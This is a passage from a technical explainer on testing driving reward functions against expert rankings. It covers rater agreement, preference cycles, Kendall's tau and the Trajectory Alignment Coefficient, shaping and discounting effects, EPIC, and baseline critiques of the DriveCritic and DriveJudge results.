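| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Needless or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation, unnecessary lane changes | 1 |

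A trajectory whose only fault is a safety fault scores 10 − 2 = 8. One that brakes needlessly and also hesitates scores 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, although it puts nobody in danger. The printed rule lets raters deduct further points at their discretion, but only from trajectories with several faults. Taken literally, this means raters could score the hesitant trajectory below the dangerous one but could never score the dangerous one lower.

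The printed safety deduction is also the same for a collision as for a near-miss. A collision often involves other faults, and one that is also illegal and follows a late reaction lowers the score to 4. But a trajectory with one safety fault and one legal fault scores 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. If each dimension counts once, a trajectory with all five faults scores 2, so any lower score depends on the rater's discretion.

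Xu and colleagues don't report how closely raters agree, though raters may well use that discretion sensibly. Anyone copying the method should keep the five deductions as well as the total. The tester can then tell apart two trajectories that both scored 8, one marked down for danger and the other for hesitation, and ask an expert to compare them directly.

### Hindsight

Waymo's raters can move through the recording and see how each candidate trajectory would fit with what other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but the car had to decide without that information. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 40 km/h in two recordings, and a child runs out from behind the van in only one of them. The car made the same decision both times, but a rater who has seen the child will probably judge it more harshly.

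*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. A tester should therefore choose one and state which it is. The return of a recorded drive includes any good or bad luck, so to check the return, the tester should show raters the whole drive and ask which outcome was better. If raters are judging the decision, they should see the video only up to the moment of choice, and the tester can then compare their answers with the reward's average return over many simulated continuations. A rater who judges both should judge the decision first.

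The reward function's ranking can depend on where the clips end, as with the collision and the swerve into the opposite lane. The same paper compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which stops just before the crash, with a clip of a car that avoids such a crash but gets scraped. If the reward function subtracts 100 points for a crash and 1 for a scrape, the first clip has a return of 0 and the second −1. The reward function therefore ranks the first higher, though most people would probably choose the second.

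The paper's explanation is that people respond to regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best outcome possible from its starting point. Regret also takes into account what can still happen after the clip ends. If the first car started out safe and can no longer avoid the wall, its regret is 100. If a scrape was the best the second car could do, its regret is 0. Letting every clip run until the danger has passed removes most of this disagreement between people and the reward function.

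Rankings also depend on what raters believe the car can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, used pairs of drives, one in which the car overtakes a slow vehicle and one in which it stays behind. Both drives are legal, but whether overtaking looks better depends on how much the rater trusts the car to return to its lane. The instructions should tell raters what the car can do, or they will each assume something different.

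Information can also be missing from the video altogether. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of simplified overhead videos made from the same data that the ranking program used. This makes the comparison fair, but if the overhead view leaves out a patch of ice, neither the people nor the program can take it into account, so their agreement isn't evidence that the program ranks driving on ice correctly.

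### How far people agree about driving

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected enough judgments in *The Reasonable Crowd* to measure how often people disagree. The team, most of whom worked at Motional, created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. On the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 65 annotators watched pairs of drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

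The team measured agreement on each pair as

$$a = \frac{|n_1 - n_2|}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of annotators who preferred each drive. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1. The majority's share of the vote is $(1+a)/2$, so a 17–7 split gives $a = 0.42$ and a majority of 71%.

| Agreement $a$ | Majority's share | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
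| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 45% |

People agreed almost completely on nearly half of the pairs and were badly split on about a fifth. All 14 annotators preferred straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road to passing much too close to a vehicle on the right. 29 of 34 preferred hitting a vehicle to hitting a pedestrian. The other five may have misjudged what happened, since Helou and colleagues admit that their videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. Annotators split 13 to 7 on one pair with a pedestrian on a crosswalk.

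These figures come from easy conditions, with always sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Annotators also found it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. But the team deliberately included difficult trade-offs, so a random sample of ordinary driving might produce less disagreement.

Helou and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes to decide which drive in each pair was better. The median annotator agreed with the resulting labels 84.1% of the time. This probably slightly overstates agreement with other people, because each annotator's own votes helped determine the labels. Still, a reward function that matches 84% of such labels does about as well as a typical annotator.

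The team also trained models to predict the labels from how badly each drive broke 14 driving rules. The most accurate type reported in detail, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), was right on 82.3% of pairs overall, 93.3% where annotators agreed most, and 60.9% where they were most divided. But on the pair with the two collisions, it ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian as better. A hand-written list of priorities, which always puts avoiding pedestrians first, was less accurate overall but got that pair right.

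### Who counts as an expert

Helou and colleagues recruited experienced drivers who were not professionals. Annotators needed at least 3,000 approved tasks on the site, an approval rating of 97%, and 20,000 miles of driving in North America, which they reported in a questionnaire. They also had to pass a test made up of easy pairs.

Other teams define "expert" differently. Waymo employs trained raters, while Song and colleagues used one of their own authors. When Muslimani and colleagues tested reward design on a simulated moon lander, the "domain expert" was also an author, who had labelled 148 pairs. One person's labels are consistent, but they can't show whether anyone else would agree.

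The right expertise depends on the question. A crash investigator can estimate how badly a pedestrian would be hurt at 40 km/h, and a driving instructor can judge whether a gap was big enough to merge into. Neither has special authority on how much a car may reduce a cyclist's safety margin to get its passenger there three minutes earlier. The cyclist's and passenger's interests conflict here, so the panel should include the people with something at stake.

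Requiring 20,000 miles of driving excludes people who don't drive and who therefore meet cars mainly as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers. The mix of motorists and other road users can decide the result. If seven motorists prefer an on-time arrival with a near-miss and four cyclists prefer a late arrival, the near-miss wins by 7 to 4. With seven cyclists and four motorists, it loses by the same margin. Reporting the votes by group shows readers whose preferences the reward function matches.

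### Measuring agreement between raters

Raters can agree often just because they both favor the same answer on most pairs. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs of one human drive and one computer-generated drive.

| | Rater 2 prefers human | Rater 2 prefers generated |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 prefers human** | 85 | 5 |
| **Rater 1 prefers generated** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 pairs. But each prefers the human drive 90% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually use:

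$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table shows why 0.44 is so much less impressive than 90%: of the ten pairs on which the first rater preferred the generated drive, the second rater agreed on only five. Data this lopsided do occur. In one part of the dataset by Song and colleagues, the human drive won 608 of 663 pairs.

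Kappa also depends on how the tester codes the answers. If the software randomly places the human drive on the left or right, and the tester records only the side chosen, each rater will choose each side about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same judgments give a kappa of 0.80. This higher kappa includes agreement that comes from a shared preference for human driving, while the lower one measures whether the raters agree on the exceptions. Both can be useful, but a kappa is hard to interpret if the report doesn't explain the coding.

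Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles raters who skipped some pairs. Showing each rater a few pairs twice, with the sides swapped, measures how often raters disagree with themselves. If they often do, the instructions or the videos need improvement. If they are consistent but disagree with each other, better instructions may not help.

### When majorities form a cycle

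A panel of experts may have no clear collective ranking even when each expert has one. Suppose three experts rank three outcomes for a passenger who has a train to catch. In the first, the car idles at the kerb and cancels the trip, which leaves time to call another car. In the second, it arrives on time after nearly hitting a cyclist. In the third, it arrives safely but too late for the train.

| Expert | Best | Middle | Worst |
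|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Late arrival | Idling | Near-miss |
| Dispatcher | Idling | Near-miss | Late arrival |
| Passenger advocate | Near-miss | Late arrival | Idling |

The safety driver ranks a late arrival best, then idling, and puts a near-miss last because it is dangerous. The dispatcher ranks idling best, then a near-miss, then a late arrival, and thinks a cancelled trip does less harm than a missed train. The passenger advocate cares most about getting there, and ranks a near-miss best, then a late arrival, then idling. Each ranking is coherent, but two-to-one majorities prefer a late arrival to idling, idling to a near-miss, and a near-miss to a late arrival. No single ranking of the three outcomes fits all of those majorities.

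A reward function always produces a ranking, so it can match at most two of the three majority preferences in the cycle. If we count each expert's three preferences separately, the best possible reward function matches five out of nine. A tester who didn't notice the cycle might blame the reward function for a disagreement among the experts.

A cycle needs at least one expert who prefers idling to the late arrival, because any two majorities of a three-person panel share a member. An expert in both the majority for idling over the near-miss and the majority for the near-miss over the late arrival must prefer idling to the late arrival. If the delay were only a few minutes, all three experts would probably prefer the late arrival, and the cycle would disappear. If three experts each picked one of the six possible orders at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%, and the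 risk grows with the number of outcomes.

Fitting a single score to the votes hides the cycle. Here each outcome wins three of its six individual comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, as if the panel were indifferent. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses the information lost when a single reward must represent such cycles. The Reasonable Crowd labels have the same limitation because they come from fitted scores. A tester should keep the individual votes, look for cycles before combining them, and report any cycle as a disagreement within the panel.

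### "Equal" and "cannot compare"

If raters can only choose one drive or the other, a 10–10 vote is hard to interpret. Everyone may have been indifferent, half the panel may have strongly preferred one drive and half the other, or, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out, people may have missed an important difference. An "equal" button helps to separate these cases, but it doesn't accommodate raters who can't decide. In the comparison format in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), they still have to pick "better", "worse" or "equal".

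Christiano and colleagues let people answer "equally good" or "unable to compare" separately. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that people couldn't compare. The distinction also matters when checking a reward function, because giving one drive a much higher return contradicts an answer of "equally good" but not one of "unable to compare".

The hand-written rule priorities in the Reasonable Crowd study left 118 of the 1,682 pairs undecided, without separating ties from pairs the priorities couldn't rank. In some of these pairs, neither drive broke any rule, so the two were equal under the rules. In most of the others, one drive passed too close to a vehicle on the left and the other too close to one on the right, and the priorities didn't specify which was worse.

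When an expert seems unsure whether two clips are equal or can't be compared, the tester can slightly improve one clip and ask again. Suppose an expert calls a near-miss and a minor crash equal. The tester shows the near-miss again with noticeably smoother braking. If the two really were equal, the expert should now prefer the near-miss. If the expert still can't choose, "cannot compare" was the better answer. It also helps to ask why the expert can't choose, since the tester can replace an unclear video but can't remove a conflict between values.

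Deleting difficult pairs can hide flaws in a reward function. Song and colleagues discarded pairs that they found too ambiguous, and *DriveJudge* later removed another 304 of the 1,166 pairs in their test set for the same reason. In these pairs, often both drives were safe, and one car crept forward while the other stayed still. The remaining pairs better test whether a reward function can pick a clear winner. But if a reward function gives creeping a much higher return than waiting, training on it could produce a car that edges forward at every crossing, and only the deleted pairs would have revealed the problem.

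## Computing agreement between a reward and a ranking

Suppose a panel has ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a safe arrival, an idle car that never leaves its parking space, a near-miss, a minor crash and a severe crash. A reward function gives these drives returns of 10, 0, 9, 4 and 3. Measuring how well the two agree takes four steps:

1. Run the reward function over the recorded states and actions of each drive and add up the results to get its return.
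2. For each pair that the experts compared, note which drive has the higher return. That is the reward's preference.
3. Count the concordant pairs, on which the experts and the reward agree, and the discordant pairs, on which they disagree.
4. Turn the counts into a score.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step, because the recording has to contain every variable the reward uses, and the tester has to choose a discount factor, a time step and a rule for when a drive ends. After that, the tester only has to count. Five outcomes make ten pairs, and in the table below the experts prefer the outcome in each row to the outcomes in the columns.

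| Return in brackets | Idle (0) | Near-miss (9) | Minor crash (4) | Severe crash (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival (10) | agree | agree | agree | agree |
| Idle (0) | | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| Near-miss (9) | | | agree | agree |
| Minor crash (4) | | | | agree |

The reward and the ranking agree on seven of the ten pairs. In the other three, the reward ranks idling too low. If the idle car's return were between 9 and 10 instead of 0, the reward would match the ranking on every pair.

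### Accuracy and Kendall's tau

Write $P$ for the number of concordant pairs and $Q$ for the number of discordant ones. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward picks the drive that the experts prefer. Without ties,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{P}{P+Q} = \frac{7}{10} = 70\%$$

Kendall's tau subtracts the errors from the successes. In its simplest version, tau-a, the divisor is the number of pairs compared, $N$:

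$$\tau_a = \frac{P-Q}{N} = \frac{7-3}{10} = 0.4$$

A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that the reward reverses every pair. When there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, so the two measures contain the same information. A tau of 0.4 then means that the reward orders 70% of pairs correctly, though people can easily misread it as 40%, and an accuracy of 90% is a tau of only 0.8.

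Tau moves in coarse steps when there are few drives. With ten pairs, correcting one raises tau by 0.2. The pairs also aren't independent. One misplaced outcome can put up to four pairs in the wrong order, so several errors can have a single cause, as the three here do.

Very different faults can produce the same score. Suppose another reward gives the safe arrival 10, the severe crash 9, the idle car 8, the near-miss 4 and the minor crash 3. It also orders seven pairs correctly, for a tau of 0.4, but all three of its errors come from ranking the severe crash too high. A developer would fix these two rewards differently, so the tester should report the discordant pairs along with the score.

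### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, is Kendall's tau-b, a version of tau that adjusts for ties:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}(D_h, D_{r,\gamma}) = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $D_h$ is the set of human preferences, and $D_{r,\gamma}$ is the set of preferences that the reward function $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$ imply for the same pairs. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the human preferences. The example has no ties, so the square root is 10 and TAC is 0.4, the same as tau-a.

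TAC uses only the pairs that the expert has compared, so it doesn't need a complete ranking. Suppose the panel can't decide between the idle car and the near-miss. The tester leaves that pair out, seven of the remaining nine agree, and TAC rises to (7 − 2)/9, or 0.56. The reward hasn't improved, so a TAC score means little unless the tester also says which pairs were left out.

Muslimani and colleagues assume that the human's preferences contain no cycles. TAC can still be computed if they do, but no reward can then reach a TAC of 1. For a cycle like the panel's over the late arrival, idling and the near-miss, the highest possible TAC is 0.33.

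The items compared can also be gambles, which the reward ranks by average return. In a driving example from the same paper, a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, although a human would probably rather stay parked. The safe trip, the parked car, the crash and the gamble make six pairs, and the reward misorders only the gamble and the parked car. TAC is therefore 0.67, whereas it would be 1 for the three certain outcomes alone.

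*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) computes TAC from tau-a instead. It uses a language model to write ten candidate rewards at a time for the racing game, then uses TAC to choose five to train on. Each label names a winner, so every pair that isn't concordant counts as discordant. With $N$ labels and $P$ concordant pairs, tau-a is therefore $(2P-N)/N$.

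A small test set can be enough to compare reward functions, at least in a simple task. Muslimani and colleagues evaluated 54 reward functions in a grid game about finding food and water, using the game's own score in place of an expert. They compared the TAC values from small sets of trajectories with those from 1,200 trajectories. With 12 trajectories, chosen to cover low, medium and high scores, the two lists of TAC values had an average Kendall correlation of 0.83, which means, ignoring ties, that they put about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order. The correlation was 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. Driving can go wrong in many more ways than a game on a four-by-four grid, so a dozen drives are unlikely to be enough.

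### Shaping and the start of the drive

Two reward functions can assign different values and still lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward doubles every return but changes no preference. A good agreement score should be the same for both functions.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. Developers use it to speed up training by giving the car hints, such as extra reward for getting closer to its destination. They choose a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, and change the reward to

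$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. Each step adds the potential of the state the car enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves, so over $T$ steps everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term for the final state shrinks to zero if the drive goes on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. Shaping then changes the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so drives that start in the same state keep their order. For gambles, $\Phi(s_0)$ is replaced by the average potential over the possible starting states.

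Muslimani and colleagues proved this for the infinite-horizon setting, in which drives never end. They also proved the converse, that shaping preserves the order for every potential only if the compared drives have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, some potential reverses the order. Suppose a drive that starts in a parking bay has a return of 0, and one that starts on a freeway has a return of −5. A potential of 0 in the bay and −10 at the freeway start leaves the parking drive at 0 and raises the freeway drive to +5. Not every potential does this, but a tester who doesn't know the shaping can't rule out a reversal.

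Because recorded drives end, the effect of shaping on a clip's return depends on where the clip ends as well as where it starts. For example, two five-second clips might have the same start, with ten steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$. In one, the car brakes for a pedestrian and covers 20 metres, and in the other it keeps going and covers 80. The unshaped reward puts the braking clip 10 points ahead. If the shaping potential equals the distance covered in metres, shaping adds $\gamma^T$ times that distance to each clip's return. After 50 steps, $\gamma^T$ is 0.605, so the braking clip gains 12 points and the other gains 48. The braking clip ends up 26 points behind, even though this kind of shaping is harmless according to the theorem.

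*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) avoids this for complete drives with the convention that the potential is zero in terminal states, such as an arrival or a crash. The end term is then zero however short the drive was. This is essential without discounting, because $\gamma^T$ stays at 1 and the end term never fades. The convention doesn't help with a clip that stops in the middle of a drive. For comparisons between arbitrary fragments, the paper proves that a change to the reward can preserve every preference only if it keeps the rewards for single steps in the same order and leaves zeros at zero. Most shaping violates at least one of these conditions.

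The tester should therefore start both drives of a pair from the same state and let them run to a real end. If the shaping term is known, removing it before computing any returns is simpler, but developers often don't keep it separate. Knox and colleagues found shaping in eight of the ten driving papers they studied closely, and none explicitly separated it from the true reward. A neural network fitted to comparisons has no separate shaping term to remove.

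### Drives of different lengths

Adding the same constant $c$ to the reward at every step can change TAC when drives end at different times, as real drives do, because the return of a longer drive includes the constant more times. If drives never end, the constant adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every return, and Muslimani and colleagues proved that TAC doesn't change.

In this example, one car receives a reward of 0.1 per step for 300 steps and then crashes, with a penalty of 20. Another car sits idle for 600 steps and receives nothing. The table gives their undiscounted returns before and after adding 0.05 to the reward at every step.

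| Reward | Crash after 300 steps | Idle for 600 steps | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | Crash |
| With 0.05 added per step | 25 | 30 | Idle |

The order changes once the constant exceeds 1/30, or about 0.033. In a pair of five-second clips, however, the constant adds 2.5 to both returns and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The two rewards therefore get the same accuracy on any set of equal-length clips, even though one of them ranks a crash above a parked car.

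This affects training too, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between returns. If all the training clips have the same length, the constant in the fitted reward is arbitrary. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that this problem arose "dramatically" in its experiments. The paper gives the example of a grid task with a reward of −1 for each step until the agent reaches a goal. Changing −1 to +1 leaves every equal-length comparison unchanged but makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy.

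In the table, the constant happens to correct the order, but it can just as easily make a correct order wrong, because it also rewards a car for taking longer to arrive. The tester can find out which it does only by including whole drives of different lengths in the test set and ending each one by the rule that training uses. Some developers avoid the problem by giving every training drive the same length, so that a crashed car stays in its final state until time runs out. The tester may do the same, but only if the developer trains the car that way.

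Dividing each return by the number of steps can rank a crash above a safe arrival. Ma and colleagues used the average reward per step because their clips varied in length and a long race doesn't naturally end within a clip. On an ordinary trip, averaging discards the difference between completing the route and completing half of it. At ten steps a second, CARLA's original reward gives 1,003 points over 600 steps to the trip that arrives safely and 501 points over 300 steps to the trip that crashes halfway. Both average about 1.67 points per step, so they almost tie. A car that arrives safely after waiting four minutes behind a van averages 0.33, far below the crash.

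### When the crash comes late

Discounting can lift a crash above a parked car, as in the earlier example of a crash after half a minute, and the effect grows the later the crash comes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 at step 600 counts for

$$1{,}000 \times 0.99^{600} \approx 2.4$$

At ten steps per second, step 600 comes one minute into the drive. By then, even a reward of 0.1 per step, which totals about 10 after discounting, outweighs the penalty.

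The agreement score therefore depends on when the crashes in the test set happen. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a 1,000-point crash penalty counts for 904 points after one second and 366 after ten. The same reward can look well aligned on a test set of early crashes and dangerous on a set of late ones. The score also depends on the time step. At five steps a second, a crash after one minute counts for 49 points, compared with 2.4 at ten steps a second.

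A poor score on late crashes doesn't show that the trained car would drive into things, because training discounts from the car's present moment, not from the start of the recording. Three seconds before an impact, the penalty counts for about 740, which gives the policy a strong incentive to brake. But when the car decides whether to set off in fog, a crash one minute later counts for only 2.4. It makes sense to test these two decisions separately, using clips that start just before the danger and whole drives that start at the kerb.

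Computing every score twice, at the training discount and at $\gamma = 1$, helps locate a fault. If the reward agrees with the expert ranking only when undiscounted, the discount causes the disagreement, and changing the collision penalty may be the wrong fix. Knox and colleagues leave the discount out, while TAC includes it, which is closer to what training maximises. Both choices are defensible, but scores computed with the discount aren't comparable to scores computed without it.

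Short clips can hide the effect of the discount factor. The return of a one-step clip is that step's reward, whatever the discount factor. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that preferences between such clips can't determine the discount factor, although changing it often changes the best policy. Even in a five-second clip at ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves the last step with 61% of its weight.

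### Distances from a known reward

Other measures compare a learned reward with the true one directly. The best known is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to work without training a policy. It first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

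The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state $s$, it lowers the subtracted average for that state by the same amount, and the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a large sample of single steps and converts it to a distance:

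$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), EPIC is insensitive to scaling, constant shifts and shaping, all of which preserve the best policy.

EPIC has advantages over counting pairs because it uses the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, and it can cover situations that appear in no recorded drive. Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on how much true return a car could lose by training on the learned reward. This limit is proportional to the EPIC distance times $16K/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ measures how badly the sample covers what the trained cars would encounter. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this factor is $1{,}600K$. If some kind of step is a hundred times rarer in the sample than in the trained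 car's driving, $K$ is at least 100, so the limit allows a large loss even when the distance is small.

*STARC* (2023) criticises EPIC on two further grounds. EPIC's guarantee concerns the absolute loss, but what matters is the loss relative to what the car could have gained. Two rewards that rank all policies in the same order can also still have an EPIC distance above zero.

EPIC is unsuitable for driving mainly because it needs a true reward to compare with, which driving lacks. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) gave this as their reason for using TAC. TAC can also compare a learned reward with a true one where one exists, as in standard robot simulations. Kharyal and colleagues used it this way on three simulated tasks, and the rewards learned by their method scored 0.72, 0.60 and 0.63 against the known rewards. If there were no ties, the learned rewards ordered between 80% and 86% of pairs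 correctly.

Even when the true reward is known, a learned reward's closeness to it can reveal little about the quality of the paths it produces. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe a user who gives equal weight to path length and smoothness. One learned reward puts 0.4 on length and 0.6 on smoothness, and another puts 0.6 on length and 0.4 on smoothness. Both are equally close to the true reward by the usual measure, the angle between the weights. Yet the reward that favors smoothness produced the better path in one scene, and the reward that favors length did in another. Prediction accuracy, the measure that needs only the user's choices, avoids comparing weights, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora warn that it depends on which choices are in the test set.

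Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to use EPIC without the true reward. The first is to train a stand-in reward on a large set of human judgements and measure distances from that. A learned reward's distance to the true reward is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's own error, but nobody knows how large that error is in driving. The second is to compare many learned rewards with each other and put more trust in the larger clusters, since several methods arrived at a similar result. This calls for caution, because seven of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested made the same mistake of ranking a crash above a parked car.

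## Judging an agreement score against simple baselines

Whether an accuracy of 76% is good depends on the pairs. A coin toss gets about half of them right, a rule that involves no judgement about driving may get many more, and a second expert may get fewer than expected. The tester needs all three figures for the same pairs to interpret the 76%.

Chance is the easiest baseline to calculate. On $n$ independent pairs, random guessing scores within about $100/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points of 50% agreement 95% of the time. That is 3 points for 1,166 pairs and 22 points for 21 pairs. If the 21 pairs come from ranking seven outcomes, the margin grows to about 31 points, because the pairs share outcomes and so aren't independent. A random ranking of seven outcomes can therefore match an expert on 16 of the 21 pairs.

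### DriveCritic and a one-line rule

Song and colleagues built a dataset of 5,730 pairs, 1,166 of them for testing. Each pair consists of a recorded human drive and an alternative from a fixed library of four-second plans. In 663 of the test pairs, one drive keeps its lane better and the other makes more progress. In the other 503, the drives differ only in progress, and the recorded one is always slower. One author labelled every test pair.

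The team then trained DriveCritic, a vision-language model (a neural network that takes images and text), to pick the better drive. It receives camera images, an overhead map of both drives, the car's speed and acceleration, and each drive's EPDMS subscores for progress and lane keeping. The table compares its accuracy with the alternatives.

| Method | Accuracy on 1,166 pairs |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
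| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model DriveCritic started from | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the same dataset | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the recorded drive | 78.2% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's counts rather than reported in the paper. The annotator preferred the recorded drive in 608 of the 663 lane-and-progress pairs and 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs. Always choosing the recorded drive would therefore match the annotator on 912 of 1,166 pairs, compared with about 886 for DriveCritic. The gap of about 26 pairs could easily be due to chance, so the two perform roughly equally well.

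The comparison is unfair to DriveCritic in one way, because the team shuffled the two drives without marking which one was recorded, so the model couldn't apply the rule. The rule also doesn't work on two new plans that no human has driven, and a reward function has to compare such plans in training. The 78.2% shows that the labels are lopsided enough for a method to score high without understanding the road, but it doesn't show that DriveCritic is useless.

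The model's inputs also partly reveal which drive is the recording. In the progress-only pairs, the recording is the slower drive. In the lane-and-progress pairs, the team's selection rules require that the recording either left its lane and has a progress score of at least 0.88, or kept its lane and has a progress score of at most 0.75. If the drive that left its lane has a progress score of 0.8, it falls below the 0.88 minimum, so the other drive must be the recording.

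Training rewarded the use of such clues because the team labelled the recorded drive as better in all 2,626 lane-and-progress pairs in the training set, without checking each pair. The team included both kinds of recording so that the model couldn't learn that leaving the lane is always right, but it could still learn to recognise recordings.

To test whether a reward function could have scored well by recognizing the recorded drive, the tester can train a small classifier on the same inputs to pick out that drive. If the classifier succeeds on most pairs, a high agreement score may reflect the same ability. It also helps to report accuracy separately for the 912 pairs that the recorded drive won and the 254 that it lost, and to average the two figures. Always choosing the recorded drive then scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%.

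### Why EPDMS scores below chance

EPDMS scores too far below 50% for chance to explain. Reversing all its choices would give 58.6%, better than GPT-5. Its score is so low because Song and colleagues chose the pairs by looking for human drives that EPDMS penalizes.

In the progress-only pairs, every other subscore is perfect, so the faster drive always gets the higher EPDMS. The annotator preferred the faster drive in only 199 of the 503 pairs. In the lane-and-progress pairs, leaving the lane lowers the score by 2/16 and each tenth of progress lost lowers it by 0.5/16, so the drive that keeps its lane scores higher unless it is more than 0.4 behind on progress. EPDMS matched the annotator on about 483 pairs in total, so it must have matched on about 284 of the 663 lane-and-progress pairs, or 43%.

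The selection suits the dataset's purpose, which was to find the faults of EPDMS. But the gap between 41.4% and 76.0% is weak evidence of how the two scores would compare on ordinary driving, where EPDMS may rank most pairs correctly.

On the project's web page, Song and colleagues give different baseline figures, 46.6% for EPDMS and 60.9% for GPT-5. Their figure for DriveCritic is still 76.0%, and they don't explain the change. Anyone who quotes a baseline should publish the code and individual verdicts with it, because a five-point difference between two versions of one result is larger than many published improvements.

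### The 304 missing pairs

DriveJudge, which the NVIDIA team published in June 2026, keeps the EPDMS rules but has a vision-language model decide which of them apply. The model takes four video frames with an overhead view and marks each of seven criteria as useful or questionable in that scene. Ordinary code then computes the score:

$$S = \prod_{m \in \text{penalties}} \big(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\big) \cdot \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} g_m w_m}$$

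Here $g_m$ is 1 for a useful criterion and 0 for a questionable one. A penalty the model switches off counts as 1, and a quality term it switches off drops out of the average. In one of the team's examples, a car moves into the opposite lane to get round a construction zone. EPDMS penalises this heavily, while DriveJudge gives it a full score of 1.00.

The team tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs after removing 304 that it considered ambiguous. On the remaining 862, DriveJudge chose the preferred drive in 82.8%, DriveCritic in 76.3% and EPDMS in 56.5%. A method that picks whichever drive is closer to the recorded one scored 70.5%. The recorded drive is at distance zero from itself, so this method is equivalent to the earlier one-line rule. DriveJudge chose the preferred drive in 106 more pairs than this method did.

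Two other figures in that comparison, 55.2% for GPT-5 and 64.8% for an image classifier, match those the DriveCritic paper reports for all 1,166 pairs. They were probably copied from that paper, because no whole number of correct answers out of 862, even averaged over two runs, gives exactly 55.20% or 64.80%. If so, they aren't comparable with the other figures.

The 70.5% also shows which pairs are missing. It equals 608 of the 862 pairs, so if the labels stayed the same, the counts are as follows.

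| Annotator's preference | All pairs | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | 912 | 608 | 304 |
| Alternative drive | 254 | 254 | 0 |
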